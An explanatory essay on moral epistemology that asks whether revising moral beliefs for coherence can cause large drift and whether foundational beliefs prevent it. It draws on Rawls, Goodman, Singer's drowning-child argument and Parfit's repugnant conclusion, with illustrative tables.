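# Can revising moral beliefs for coherence lead far from where one began, and do foundational beliefs prevent it?

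## What is it to revise moral beliefs for coherence, and what counts as drift?

People hold many moral beliefs and sometimes notice that some of them do not fit together. Revising for coherence means changing some of those beliefs so that the whole set fits together better. The practice falls within moral epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes a moral belief justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method built on this practice as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

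Suppose Ruth thinks it is wrong to make an animal suffer badly for a minor pleasure. She also thinks there is nothing wrong with the cheap chicken she buys every week. Then she reads about how the chickens live, and she can no longer keep both beliefs as they stand. She could stop thinking that the chicken is all right, soften the general claim, or look for some difference between chickens and the animals she had in mind. The conflict alone does not settle which she should do.

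### Judgments, principles and the movement between them

Ruth's view about the chicken is a moral judgment. Her view about suffering serves as a principle, a general moral claim meant to account for many judgments. Judgments and principles differ mostly in their role, since people can also have firm judgments about quite general matters.

Philosophers usually exclude some judgments from the process. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He kept considered judgments, which a person makes when informed, calm and without a personal stake. If Ruth owned shares in a poultry company, her judgment about the chicken would not qualify.

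The modern source of the back-and-forth between judgments and principles is a discussion of logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that a rule of inference is justified by its agreement with the particular inferences people make and accept, and that those inferences are justified by following the rules. He admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous. People amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. For Goodman, the resulting agreement is all the justification that rules and inferences need. So in his account, when a rule and an inference conflict, the reasoner gives up whichever she is less reluctant to lose.

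Rawls carried the idea into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. The term refers both to the method of adjusting judgments and principles to each other and to the state in which they agree. Rawls started from convictions he called "provisional fixed points", such as the injustice of racial discrimination, and from principles that people would choose in a fair situation. When these conflicted, he sometimes changed the description of that situation and sometimes withdrew a judgment. He did not expect the resulting agreement to be permanent, since a new case or argument can upset it.

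Rawls also thought that once a moral reasoner sees the principles behind her judgments, she may want to change the judgments, even when the principles fit them perfectly. An astronomer who dislikes an accurate theory of the planets, by contrast, cannot change their motions to suit a more elegant one. This odd feature of the method matters a great deal for anyone worried about where it might lead, because the judgments that serve as its data are open to revision.

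How far she moves from her initial judgments depends on what she takes into account. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she looks for principles that match those judgments and adjusts the few that don't fit. Even this can change her mind about a particular issue. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the method, gives an example in an earlier *Reflective Equilibrium* entry for the same encyclopedia. Many people start out thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. They then notice that everyone ages, while people do not change race. A rule that treats the old and the young differently, applied over whole lifetimes, need not leave one person worse off than another. Some who see this come to accept rationing by age under certain conditions.

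In wide reflective equilibrium the reasoner also tests her judgments against rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, meaning theories about other matters that bear on the question. Ruth would have to consider what biologists know about pain in birds, and whether a creature must be able to reason before it can have moral claims. Ideally she would examine every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could, and settled for comparing a few leading views. But he thought that moral philosophy should aim at the wide kind, and he accepted that under it a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift". (Other critics have the opposite worry, that the method changes too little.)

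### What coherence consists of

Coherence, or how well beliefs fit together, has three parts: consistency, mutual support and systematicity. Beliefs are consistent when they could all be true at once. They support one another when some give reasons for others or explain them. A set of principles is more systematic when it covers more with fewer principles.

Consistency alone is easy to achieve. Ruth can add "except chickens" to her principle, but nothing else she believes explains why chickens should be exempt, and she now needs a special clause as well as a principle. If she had learned that chickens hardly feel pain, that belief about biology would support the exemption, and she could leave the principle as it was. She could also keep the principle intact by giving up her judgment about the chicken, but she may then find that the principle applies to pigs, and perhaps to fish, about which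 she had never had a view. A reasoner who values systematicity will keep running into cases like this.

A belief can also seem better supported than it is. If someone believes that nobody should be very badly off, adopts a theory of free will because it would help to justify that belief, and then cites the theory as further evidence for the belief, he counts the same judgment twice. Daniels therefore required background theories to have some support independent of the judgments that the principles are meant to match. Without that support, a wide equilibrium would justify the principles no better than a narrow one.

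Philosophers disagree about what coherence includes. Christoph Baumberger and Georg Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* (2021), treat simplicity and scope as goals of inquiry that a coherent position might still fail to serve. They describe a "progressive" pull from such goals and a "conservative" pull from the reasoner's commitments, including those she acquires during the process from observation or testimony. On their account, a position is in reflective equilibrium only if it is stable between the two pulls, so coherence alone is not enough. Strict coherentists disagree, for a reason that goes back to an old problem about where justification comes from.

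### The regress of reasons

If Ruth is asked why it is wrong to make an animal suffer for a minor pleasure, she may say that suffering is bad. If she is then asked why suffering is bad, she will need another reason or have none to give. James van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, sets out the problem as four claims that each sound right: some beliefs are justified; a belief is justified only if another belief serves as a reason for it; that other belief must itself be justified; and no belief can be among its own reasons, even indirectly. Anyone who accepts all four is committed to an endless chain of reasons.

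Some philosophers accept the endless chain, some conclude that no belief is justified, and some let the chain stop at beliefs that are themselves unjustified. Van Cleve thinks the two leading contenders are foundationalism and coherentism. Foundationalists hold that some justified beliefs do not need another belief as their reason. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified only by how well they fit with other beliefs, so they allow support to run in a circle. They usually have in mind a large web in which each belief draws support from many others, rather than a small loop in which A supports B and B supports A.

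A foundational belief has some justification that does not come from other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* more strictly defines it as a belief that does not depend on other beliefs for its justification at all. The looser definition also covers foundations that need some support from other beliefs. Foundations therefore differ in strength, and these differences matter for revision. Van Cleve takes three grades of strength from the epistemologist Laurence BonJour, who distinguished them in 1985.

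Strong foundations are infallible, certain, indubitable or incorrigible. If Ruth's belief that cruelty is wrong had this status, no later argument could give her reason to revise it. Modest foundations, which BonJour calls "moderate", are justified enough for knowledge without help from other beliefs, but they can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism* gives the example of a grandmother who sees what looks like her hand. She is fully justified in believing that she has hands, but she would have to reconsider if she learned that she had been fitted with a lifelike prosthesis. Weak foundations start with only a little credibility and need coherence to raise it to the level that knowledge requires.

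Van Cleve uses witnesses to show how coherence could make beliefs more likely to be true. Suppose two witnesses independently answer a yes-or-no question, and they tell the truth with probabilities p and q. If they agree, the probability that they are right is pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]. Two witnesses who are each right 60 percent of the time are about 69 percent likely to be right when they agree. Two who are right half the time gain nothing. When there are more possible answers, less reliable witnesses can also gain from agreeing, though each must still do better than chance. On a question with ten possible answers, witnesses who are right only 30 percent of the time are 62 percent likely to be right when they agree. Moral judgments differ from this kind of testimony, and nobody knows what "chance" would be for them. But the example shows why many philosophers think coherence can support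 beliefs only if they already have some credibility of their own.

In practice, coherentism and foundationalism have moved close together. Most influential coherence theorists give some beliefs a special role, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out, and other philosophers often classify their theories as weak foundationalism. Reflective equilibrium can be read either way. Rawls wrote that justification is a matter of many considerations supporting one another, with no appeal to self-evidence, and most interpreters call the method coherentist. Those who read it as weakly foundationalist point out that even an elegant principle changes the equilibrium only if the reasoner's considered judgments come to support it. On their reading, those judgments carry some weight just because she holds them.

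### A ship rebuilt at sea

Coherentists' best-known picture of revising beliefs comes from Otto Neurath, a philosopher of science. Sailors on the open sea have to rebuild their ship and cannot start again from the bottom. They can replace any part, but not every part at once, because they have to stand on the rest of the ship while they work. When they take out a beam, they must put in a new one immediately. Ernest Sosa's *The Raft and the Pyramid* turns the ship into a raft and contrasts it with the foundationalist's pyramid, whose base supports every other part and rests on none of them.

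Small repairs can eventually replace all of Neurath's ship, though people often take comfort from the picture. Kevin Patton's textbook chapter *Anchors Aweigh* includes it partly to warn students against changing too much of what they believe too quickly, which seems fair as advice about any one repair. But the chapter also quotes Neurath saying that the ship can be "shaped entirely anew, but only by gradual reconstruction". Suppose the ship has 100 planks and the crew never replaces more than five at a time. Each repair leaves at least 95 planks as they were, yet after twenty repairs there may be no original plank left. The rule limits how fast the ship changes but not how much it can change in total.

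### Drift and the cost of revision

Drift is a large net change in moral beliefs that results from a series of revisions, each of which seemed small and justified. Someone converted overnight by a single book has not drifted, because the large change happened all at once. Nor has someone who drops a belief in March and takes it back in June, because the two revisions leave no net change. Each revision must have seemed justified to the person who made it, but the change counts as drift whether or not she was right about that, and whether or not her beliefs ended up worse.

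In 1985 the philosopher David Copp argued that reflective equilibrium gives a person a drifting standard of justification, because she can change her mind while the relevant facts stay the same. Drift, as this report uses the word, is about where the beliefs end up, and a coherentist could admit that it happens without thinking that anything has gone wrong.

Suppose Ruth gives up chicken, and then fish. Some years later she decides that suffering matters just as much when no human causes it, and she eventually comes to believe that people ought to stop foxes from killing rabbits wherever they can do so safely. To judge how large this change is, we compare her first beliefs with her last and ignore the route, although it is not obvious whether to count the beliefs that differ or to give the central ones more weight. She would almost certainly have refused the final position if someone had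 presented it to her all at once when she gave up chicken. But her refusal would not show much by itself, because she had not yet met the arguments, and people also resist true theorems before they have seen the proofs.

A large change in someone's moral beliefs is not necessarily a mistake, even if she would have rejected it at the outset. A man brought up to think slavery acceptable might come to condemn it by small steps. He might well have rejected that conclusion when he started, but he would be right. A single small revision can also be mistaken, even if the person would have accepted it at any point in his life.

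A reasoner might be held back by a revision cost, which is whatever counts against giving up a belief apart from any loss of coherence. This is different from how much else depends on the belief. If Ruth stopped believing that suffering is bad, dozens of her other beliefs would lose their support, but that is a loss of coherence, which a strict coherentist already counts. To isolate a revision cost, imagine two equally coherent sets of beliefs, one that keeps a belief she now holds and one that replaces it with its opposite. If she still has a reason to prefer the set that keeps it, giving up the belief has a revision cost. Reluctance alone is not enough, since it can come from habit or vanity. Baumberger and Brun accept a cost of roughly this kind. They write of weighing gains elsewhere against the cost of giving up commitments, and they require a reasoner to be able to explain why she dropped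 the ones she did.

The case for foundations starts from the thought that, for a pure coherentist, giving up a belief is no loss in itself. If only coherence counts, Ruth has no reason to keep a belief just because she already holds it, or because it has some credibility apart from its fit with the rest. Whenever a slightly different set of beliefs is more coherent, she should move to it, and then to the next, without ever comparing the new set with the one she started with. Her first beliefs would survive only if they happened to keep fitting. To hold her near them, some beliefs would need a standing that does not come from coherence, and the foundationalist says that any belief with that standing is foundational. So, the argument concludes, unless some moral beliefs are foundational, nothing holds a reasoner near her starting point.

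## How much change does coherence ask for?

Coherence requires at least consistency, and a reasoner can usually achieve that by giving up only a few beliefs. Suppose someone has 200 moral beliefs that include five contradictions, each a group of beliefs that cannot all be true. She can remove a contradiction by dropping any one belief in the group, and dropping a belief never creates a new contradiction. So she has to give up at most five of her 200 beliefs.

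Many moral conflicts don't require even that much. In *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, Max Khan Hayward (2017) argues that people can hold almost any two moral principles without contradicting themselves. For example, one principle might be that we have a reason to do as much good as possible, and another that we have a reason not to lie. Someone who accepts only the first, and sees that a lie would do the most good, may conclude that she has a reason to lie and no reason not to. That conclusion contradicts the second principle, but someone who accepts both principles never draws it. She concludes that she has a reason to lie and a reason not to, which is uncomfortable but consistent. Practical reasoning is what logicians call non-monotonic, which means that an extra premise can take a conclusion away, as it never can in ordinary logic. Here, the second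 principle blocks the conclusion that would have contradicted it.

Duties are harder to reconcile than reasons, since many philosophers deny that anyone can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Hayward leaves that question open because he thinks most moral beliefs concern reasons, which come in degrees and can support opposite actions. Real contradictions come from principles that deny there are any opposing reasons, such as "nothing ever counts in favour of lying". Few people believe such principles. Even someone who thinks lying is always wrong will usually admit that a lie might spare a friend some pain, but say that the wrongness outweighs this.

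Ruth's two beliefs about chicken conflict once she knows how the birds live. But she can make them consistent, and still buy a chicken every week, by softening both into claims about reasons: the suffering counts against buying the chicken, and the price and taste count in favour.

Hayward concludes that removing contradictions "won't get us very far away from our starting points", which worries him because he thinks those starting points contain a lot of error. This is his impression of what people believe, and he has no count to support it. It seems right for beliefs about reasons but less so for verdicts. If Ruth thinks buying the chicken is permissible all things considered, she can't consistently think it is wrong all things considered, and people have plenty of beliefs of this kind.

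### What systematicity adds

*Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* sets two requirements beyond consistency. Some path of justification must connect each principle of a theory to all the others, and the theory must answer every moral question that counts as legitimate under the theory. Ruth's softened beliefs fail the second requirement because she has a reason on each side and no account of which outweighs the other. She cannot say what she should do if the price doubles or the farmer gives the birds more room. To answer, she needs a general way of weighing suffering against pleasure, and it will apply to much more than chicken. Both requirements concern only how a theory's principles relate to one another, so a theory could meet them and still fit hardly any of the judgments that people make.

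The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares moral theorizing to drawing a curve through data points, which stand for moral judgments. A wiggly curve passes through nearly all of them, while a straight line is simpler but misses more. Since a moral reasoner can revise her judgments, preferring a simpler theory also means being willing to change the ones it doesn't fit.

How many moral judgments someone revises for coherence can be very sensitive to how much she values simplicity. Suppose Ruth has 100 moral judgments. Six principles together fit 97 of them, and a single principle fits 85. Choosing the single principle would mean giving up 12 more judgments to have five fewer principles, or 2.4 judgments per principle. If she is willing to give up only two judgments for each principle removed, she keeps the six principles and revises three judgments. If she is willing to give up three, she adopts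 the single principle and revises fifteen.

She could also refuse to draw any curve and do whatever seems reasonable in each case. This fits all her judgments, so she doesn't have to revise any of them. Carlsmith considers the objections that a slaveholder could have said the same and that she will have no principles to guide her when her intuitions give no answer. He takes both seriously, but doubts that either is decisive for people who think there is no moral truth to discover.

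### Utilitarianism as the example

Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare, shows how far a preference for simplicity can move someone from their earlier moral beliefs. Richard Ngo discusses it in *Value systematization*, which covers both AI systems and people. He defines systematization as coming to see one's earlier values as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope, and compares it to physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists have to balance simplicity against fit with the data, while Ngo thinks simplicity in values competes with "conservatism", or preserving the values and goals one already has.

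On this account, utilitarians start from much the same intuitions as everyone else. They notice that honesty, kindness and fairness mostly make people's lives go better, and they come to care mainly about welfare. This new value covers most of what they cared about before, and they can use it to settle questions that their old values left open. But they also have to condemn whatever it doesn't cover, and so accept many conclusions that other people find terrible. Ngo thinks this is why utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

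One of those conclusions concerns population. Carlsmith derives it from three principles that sound harmless:

- Making everyone who exists better off, and also adding some new lives worth living, makes the world better.
- Between two worlds with the same population, the one with more total welfare, higher average welfare and a more equal distribution is better.
- If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

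The argument starts with a utopia of 5 billion people, each with a welfare of 100. Raising each of them to 101 and adding 1,000 billion creatures (lizards, in Carlsmith's version) with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, improves the world by the first principle. Another world has the same number of inhabitants as this improved one, but each has a welfare of 1.6. Its total welfare is higher, at 1,608 billion instead of 1,505 billion, its average is higher too, and everyone is equal. So by the second principle it is better still, and by the third it is better than the utopia. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, and the same argument applies to any finite utopia, however happy.

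Hayward's way of avoiding contradictions, which is to say that there are reasons on both sides, doesn't help here because "better" compares the two worlds as wholes. Anyone who accepts the three principles and still prefers the utopia has contradicted herself. She would not have run into this contradiction if she had kept to judgments about particular cases. It arises because the principles are general enough to cover worlds she had never thought about. Consistency can therefore require a lot of change once a reasoner has adopted principles for the sake of systematicity.

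Some of Carlsmith's friends accept the argument's conclusion because they believe it is the moral truth, though they say they would choose the utopia if they were free to. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who chooses the utopia and would rather leave this part of ethics vague until someone finds rules that suit his intuitions better. In Ngo's terms, the friends gave up some conservatism, while Alexander gave up some simplicity.

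Systematizing some values can also create pressure to drop the ones left out. Ngo imagines an agent that has folded all but one of its values into a single broad value. The remaining value was no more complicated than the others to begin with, but it now looks disproportionately complicated, and dropping it would make the agent's values considerably simpler overall. In people, the urge to systematize varies by subject. Ngo remarks that we rarely feel it about our tastes in food, and he suspects that we feel it most strongly about morality.

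### Too conservative, or too permissive?

The best-known early critics of reflective equilibrium thought it required too little change. David Weissbord sets out their case in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*. In 1974 Peter Singer, a utilitarian, asked why anyone should test moral theories against intuitive judgments. He thought those judgments were likely to have come from "discarded religious systems", "warped views of sex and bodily functions", and customs that had once helped a group to survive. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that testing beliefs only for coherence might be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices", and that people need to step outside their moral tradition and find out which parts of it they can still justify.

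Brandt's second complaint was that coherence could not justify beliefs that had no credibility of their own. "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" he asked. More revision answers the charge of conservatism, but if Brandt was right, it does not answer this complaint, because the reasoner would only be exchanging one set of fictions for another.

Singer later used evolutionary psychology to press his objection. Many people think it right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he argued that people react more strongly to the footbridge case because their ancestors lived with close-up violence for a very long time, whereas killing by diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. He saw no moral importance in that difference.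 In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), he also denied that utilitarianism's clashes with common intuitions count heavily against it. Someone who agreed with him could discount a whole class of judgments at once.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can accept all of this. If Singer convincingly explains where these intuitions come from, his explanation becomes one of the reasoner's background theories, and she revises the judgments it discredits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this kind of answer exasperates critics. Singer himself called the wide method "close to vacuous", and Joseph Raz thought it was "not a method in moral philosophy at all", since it amounts to little more than advice to be informed and consistent. Encyclopedia.com's article on reflective equilibrium adds that someone with the right starting beliefs, held stubbornly enough, could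 reach equilibrium on virtually any view, including nihilism or totalitarianism.

Critics have objected both that the method changes too little and that it permits anything, and Singer has made both objections. They are compatible, since the first applies best to the narrow method and the second to the wide one. A method that lets a reasoner follow any argument she finds convincing can take her a long way, but it doesn't determine in advance which way she will go. T. M. Scanlon replies that even the wide method forbids her to single out a class of judgments beforehand as justified on some other basis, or to refuse to consider a class at all. This restriction would trouble a foundationalist who wanted to settle at the outset which moral beliefs were foundational, but it does little to limit where a reasoner may end up.

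### Conservative and radical versions

Rawls's remark that a person's sense of justice might undergo a "radical shift" is a partial answer to the charge of conservatism. Michael DePaul went further by distinguishing two versions of the method. In the conservative version, a reasoner revises a belief only when it conflicts with others, and how firmly she held each belief at the start decides which one she gives up. DePaul suggested that once she has listed her beliefs and how strongly she holds them, perhaps a machine could do the rest. In the radical version, she may adopt whatever beliefs reflection leads her to, even if they conflict with her earlier commitments. She might read Marx or Nietzsche and be convinced by a whole outlook that contradicts most of what she used to believe.

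In Encyclopedia.com's article, a "radical" change is one that breaks with the reasoner's earlier beliefs, however many beliefs it involves. Even a change to a single belief can be radical. If a principle she holds very firmly conflicts with forty of her judgments, the conservative version may require her to revise all forty. A conservative method can therefore produce large changes, as long as something she already believed more firmly requires each one. It can also produce drift through a series of modest steps.

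DePaul defends the radical version in *Balance and Refinement* (1993). He argues that making beliefs cohere is necessary but not enough, and that a moral inquirer should also ask whether her experience of life, including novels, films and plays, has left her judgment naive or corrupted. Carl Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, agrees, and objects that the conservative version treats people as if they already knew as much about morality as they ever will. He wants reasoners to study other people's moral views and seek out experiences that might offset their own biases. A white middle-class man, for example, might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. Knight thinks that someone who does all this will often notice when she holds a judgment only because of an outdated view of religion or sex, and will drop it, though he admits that a deep enough prejudice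 could survive.

Knight also objects to Rawls's rule of setting aside hesitant judgments. Rawls meant the rule to keep out unreliable judgments, but Knight's example shows that it can also lead to far more revision. Suppose two principles, P and Q, each give a verdict on the same ten cases. Someone leans weakly towards P's verdict in nearly every case but is completely sure that Q is right about one. Under Rawls's rule only that one judgment counts, so she has to accept Q and change her mind about most of the cases. If she counts her weaker judgments too, she may well end up accepting P and changing very little.

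Catherine Elgin takes a position between the two versions. In *Considered Judgment* (1996) she gives a reasoner's initial commitments a presumption in their favour. The reasoner should not give one up without a reason, but a consideration with no initial standing can still dislodge it. Elgin worries that a set of beliefs might fit together only because someone has ignored whatever didn't fit, and the initial commitments help guard against that. Antti Kauppinen and Jaakko Hirvelä describe the method similarly in a handbook chapter (2022), saying that people should take their moral convictions seriously unless they have a specific reason to doubt them.

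How much a weak presumption in favor of existing beliefs preserves depends on what counts as a reason to revise them. It stops someone from swapping one belief for another on a whim. But if any gain in coherence is reason enough, the presumption will hardly slow revision, because it gives way whenever a slightly more coherent set of beliefs is available. To do more, it must sometimes outweigh a gain in coherence. None of these philosophers specifies how much weight it should have, though computer simulations have since tried different weights.

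### Which belief has to go?

A reasoner who has decided how much she values simplicity and how much weight to give her starting beliefs may still not know which belief to revise. Carlsmith gives a familiar example of three claims that each seem right. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. There is no morally important difference between the two cases. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three.

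Dropping any one of them restores consistency, but the consequences differ greatly. If she drops the first, she must accept that people may let a child drown to save their clothes, which hardly anyone can believe. If she drops the second, the same reasoning applies to holidays and restaurant meals, and she may have to change how she spends most of her money. If she drops the third, she can keep both verdicts, but she must explain how the cases differ. If she says that distance matters, she must decide whether injuring someone far away is also less serious than injuring someone nearby.

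The philosopher D. W. Haslett made this a general objection to reflective equilibrium. He argued that when two principles contradict each other, coherence requires giving one up but doesn't determine which. That is a little too strong, because one of the principles may fit much better with the reasoner's other beliefs. Often, though, each way of resolving the conflict makes her beliefs more coherent in one respect and less coherent in another, so she has to rely on which belief seems more likely to be true. Knight accepts this but thinks Haslett is asking for the impossible, since any method of justifying moral beliefs would have to rely on somebody's judgment to make the choice. Two people who begin with the same three beliefs about the drowning child may therefore resolve the conflict differently. If one gives away most of her money and the other decides that distance matters, they will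 test the next hard case against different beliefs.

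## How can small revisions add up to a large change?

A person who decides that she must help the distant child has changed only one belief. But the old belief helped support others, which she may now find harder to keep.

Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) shows how far someone might have to go in revising their moral beliefs. He wrote it while nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Britain had given them about £15 million and had spent over £275 million on developing Concorde. Singer's main premise was that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, you should wade into a pond to save a drowning child, because muddy clothes matter much less than a death. He thought the principle looked almost uncontroversial, but warned that anyone who acted on it would have to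 live very differently.

A reader who accepts this principle and sees what follows from it changes her mind all at once. She could also reach the same view through a series of small revisions.

### Six claims about giving

The example below arranges six claims, all based on Singer's essay, in a chain. The chain and its numbers are an invention.

| | Claim | Points for treating it like the claim above | Coherence after accepting every claim this far |
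|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | You must ruin your coat to save a child drowning in front of you. | – | 10 |
| b1 | You must do so even if other people nearby could help and are doing nothing. | 5 | 11 |
| b2 | You must give the price of a coat to save a child far away. | 4 | 12 |
| b3 | You must go on giving, instead of buying clothes you don't need for warmth. | 3 | 13 |
| b4 | You must give up everything else that has no moral significance. | 2 | 14 |
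| b5 | You must give until you are as badly off as those you help. | 1 | 15 |

Treating two neighbouring claims alike, by accepting both or rejecting both, earns more points when the difference between them is harder to defend.

Singer argues against drawing a line at any of these places. He thinks it is absurd to suppose that you are excused because other people are standing around the pond doing nothing. He also rejects the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough for the refugees, since not everyone will actually give it. Distance makes a practical difference at most, because relief workers can direct our help almost as well as we could direct it to a neighbour. Clothes that we buy to look well dressed meet no important need, so giving away the money we would spend on them is a duty and not an act of charity.

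The last two claims correspond to two versions of his principle. The moderate version requires people to give up only what has no moral significance, and Singer thought even this might end the consumer society. The strong version, which he believes is correct, requires a donor to keep giving until another gift would cause her as much suffering as it relieved, at which point she would be living much as the refugees do.

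Suppose Ruth accepts b0 and rejects the other five claims. (Most people would accept b1 from the start, so for them the process begins one step later.) She treats every neighbouring pair alike except b0 and b1, so she misses 5 of the 15 available points and has 10. If she accepts b1, she gains those 5 points but loses 4 because she now treats b1 and b2 differently, which leaves her with 11. If she then accepts b2, she gains 4 and loses 3, and so on down the table until she accepts b5 and has all 15. Each revision changes one verdict and makes her beliefs slightly more coherent, and together the revisions reverse five of her six verdicts.

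She could also have reached 15 in one step by dropping b0. She would then reject all six claims and think that nobody ever has to give up a coat to save a child. If she cared only about coherence, she would have no reason to prefer the long route. If she also wanted to keep as many of her old verdicts as possible, she would have a reason to prefer the short one.

Ruth drifts only if she holds b0 firmly. Suppose b0 has a weight of 6. Dropping it would then gain 5 points of coherence but lose 6 of weight, so she accepts b1 instead, the only other single change that would make her beliefs more coherent. The weight is a penalty for giving up a belief, and b0 is the only belief in the example that has one. Weights on her other verdicts might stop her sooner. Daniel Koltonski describes Singer's argument in similar terms, as starting from "secure moral convictions" about rescue. Holding b0 firmly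 leads Ruth to change all her other verdicts to fit it, although people usually expect a firm belief to keep a reasoner where she is.

### Why no step looks large

At the start, it would have made no sense for Ruth to accept b2 on its own, because doing so would have cut her coherence from 10 to 3. Her rejection of b2 fitted with her rejection of b1 and b3, and those two links are worth 7 points. Once she has accepted b1, accepting b2 gains her a point, even though she has learned nothing new about distance. Her view of b1 now supports accepting b2 instead of rejecting it. The same thing happens further down the table, where each revision turns some of the support for the next belief into pressure to revise it.

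The opposite happens to b0. After the first revision, b1 supports it, so dropping b0 would lower her coherence from 11 to 6 even if b0 had no weight of its own. Her firmness about the pond therefore matters only at the first step.

Ruth also judges each revision from the position she has most recently reached. When she considers b5, she already gives up every luxury and only has to decide whether to go from 14 points to 15. The score doesn't reflect that she once rejected the four claims before it. Singer makes a similar point about societies. If people think a rich man is very generous for giving away 5 percent of his income, a proposal that everyone should give half will sound absurd to them. In a society that thought nobody should have more than enough while others had too little, the same proposal might seem narrow-minded.

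Small revisions to moral beliefs can add up in the same way as small gifts of money. Suppose a woman with $60,000 gives it away $200 at a time, and each time asks only whether she can spare the next $200. After 200 gifts she has $20,000 left, yet no single gift took as much as 1 percent of what she had when she made it. Philosophers call this approach iterative. On an aggregative approach, she would also count what she had already given. Garrett Cullity, in *Requirement* (2004), rejects the iterative approach but not the aggregative one, and his view is demanding but leaves room for some personal spending. Someone revising her moral beliefs could likewise judge each revision together with all the earlier ones, but coherence alone gives her no reason to do so.

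The example makes drift look easier than it is. If every link were worth 3 points, Ruth would score 12 whether or not she accepted b1, so nothing would push her to accept it. If the links ran from 1 up to 5 instead, accepting b1 would lower her score from 14 to 13. She drifts because each line is a little easier to defend than the one before it, so every revision leaves her with a less awkward inconsistency. That seems roughly right for the two ends of Singer's argument, though the links in the middle are more doubtful. Hardly anyone thinks that idle bystanders excuse you, and plenty of people would defend a line between giving up luxuries and making yourself destitute.

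The final principle may also conflict with the starting belief. In *Draining the pond* (2020), Anton Markoč argues that Singer's principle would require you to let the child in front of you drown whenever that would let you save more children elsewhere. If Ruth's coat would sell for $400, and $200 saves a distant child, then under the principle she should keep the coat dry, sell it and save two. Someone who had adopted the principle to treat all children alike would then have to choose between it and b0, the belief she had refused to give up.

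### Parfit's chain of populations

Carlsmith's derivation of the repugnant conclusion goes from a utopia to a vast population with barely tolerable lives in a single round, so anyone would notice how far it had taken them. The philosopher Derek Parfit had earlier reached the same conclusion gradually, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He begins with a world, A, in which everyone has a very good life. A second world, A+, also contains another group of the same size, whose lives are worth living but less good. The two groups live on opposite sides of the Atlantic before anyone has crossed it, so neither affects the other and there is no injustice between them. Parfit calls adding such a group "mere addition". A third world, B, has as many people as A+, all with the same quality of life, about four-fifths as high as in A.

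To see where this leads, suppose A has a million people with a welfare of 100 each. Each round adds as many new people as there already are, at half the current level of welfare, and then brings everyone to 80 percent of that level. (Parfit does not give these numbers, apart from the four-fifths.)

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
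| 1 | 2 million | 80 | 160 million |
| 5 | 32 million | 32.8 | 1.05 billion |
| 10 | 1.02 billion | 10.7 | 11 billion |
| 20 | 1.05 trillion | 1.15 | 1.21 trillion |

Both steps in a round are hard to object to. The added people have lives worth living and harm nobody, so it is hard to believe that the world would have been better if they had never existed. In the second step, the worse-off half rise from 50 to 80 and the better-off half fall from 100 to 80, so the gain is bigger than the loss and goes to those who have less. Parfit thinks that to deny this is an improvement, we would have to hold that the best-off people matter most, which he calls the Elitist View. Parfit (1996) later wrote that these two beliefs were harder to deny than the belief that B is worse than A.

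Most people at first think that B is worse than A. Someone who changes her mind about that one comparison hasn't accepted anything terrible, since life in B is still very good. But B is related to the next world, C, just as A was related to B, so she will find it awkward to refuse the reasoning she has already accepted once. The sacrifices also get smaller, from 20 points of welfare for each of the best-off people in the first round to about 0.3 in the twentieth.

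Parfit considers the objection that this is a trick, because the extra people in A+ make nobody worse off, but by the time we reach B the original group has lost a good deal. He answers by separating the two comparisons. He supposes that the world was actually like A+ in the ninth century and never turned into B. We can still ask whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never lived, and whether a change to B would have been an improvement. If the first answer is no and the second is yes, B is not worse than A, and we can conclude this without overlooking anyone's loss.

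That answers the charge of trickery about a single round, but it doesn't make the total loss any smaller. Someone who thinks about one comparison at a time will still never compare a welfare of 100 with one of 1.15.

Parfit himself pointed out a better way to leave the chain. The first half of each round may show only that A+ is not worse than A, and a series of worlds, each not worse than the one before, can end in a world that is worse than the first. Similarly, when judging writers for a prize, we might think that a novelist is neither better nor worse than either of two poets, while being sure that the first poet is worse than the second. This is possible because poets and novelists are only roughly comparable. If worlds are too, then C may be no worse than B, and B no worse than A, though C is worse than A. The argument therefore needs "full comparability among populations", as the Stanford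 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* says.

Parfit then built a version without this weakness in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004, first published in 1986). It starts from A+. The next world, Alpha, raises both of the existing groups to a level of 105 and adds a great many groups at 45. Everyone in A+ would be better off in Alpha, so Parfit can say that Alpha is better, not just no worse. In the world after that, one of the groups at 105 loses a little and an equally large group at 45 gains much more. Repeated over a hundred passes through the argument, these steps lead to a huge population whose lives are barely worth living.

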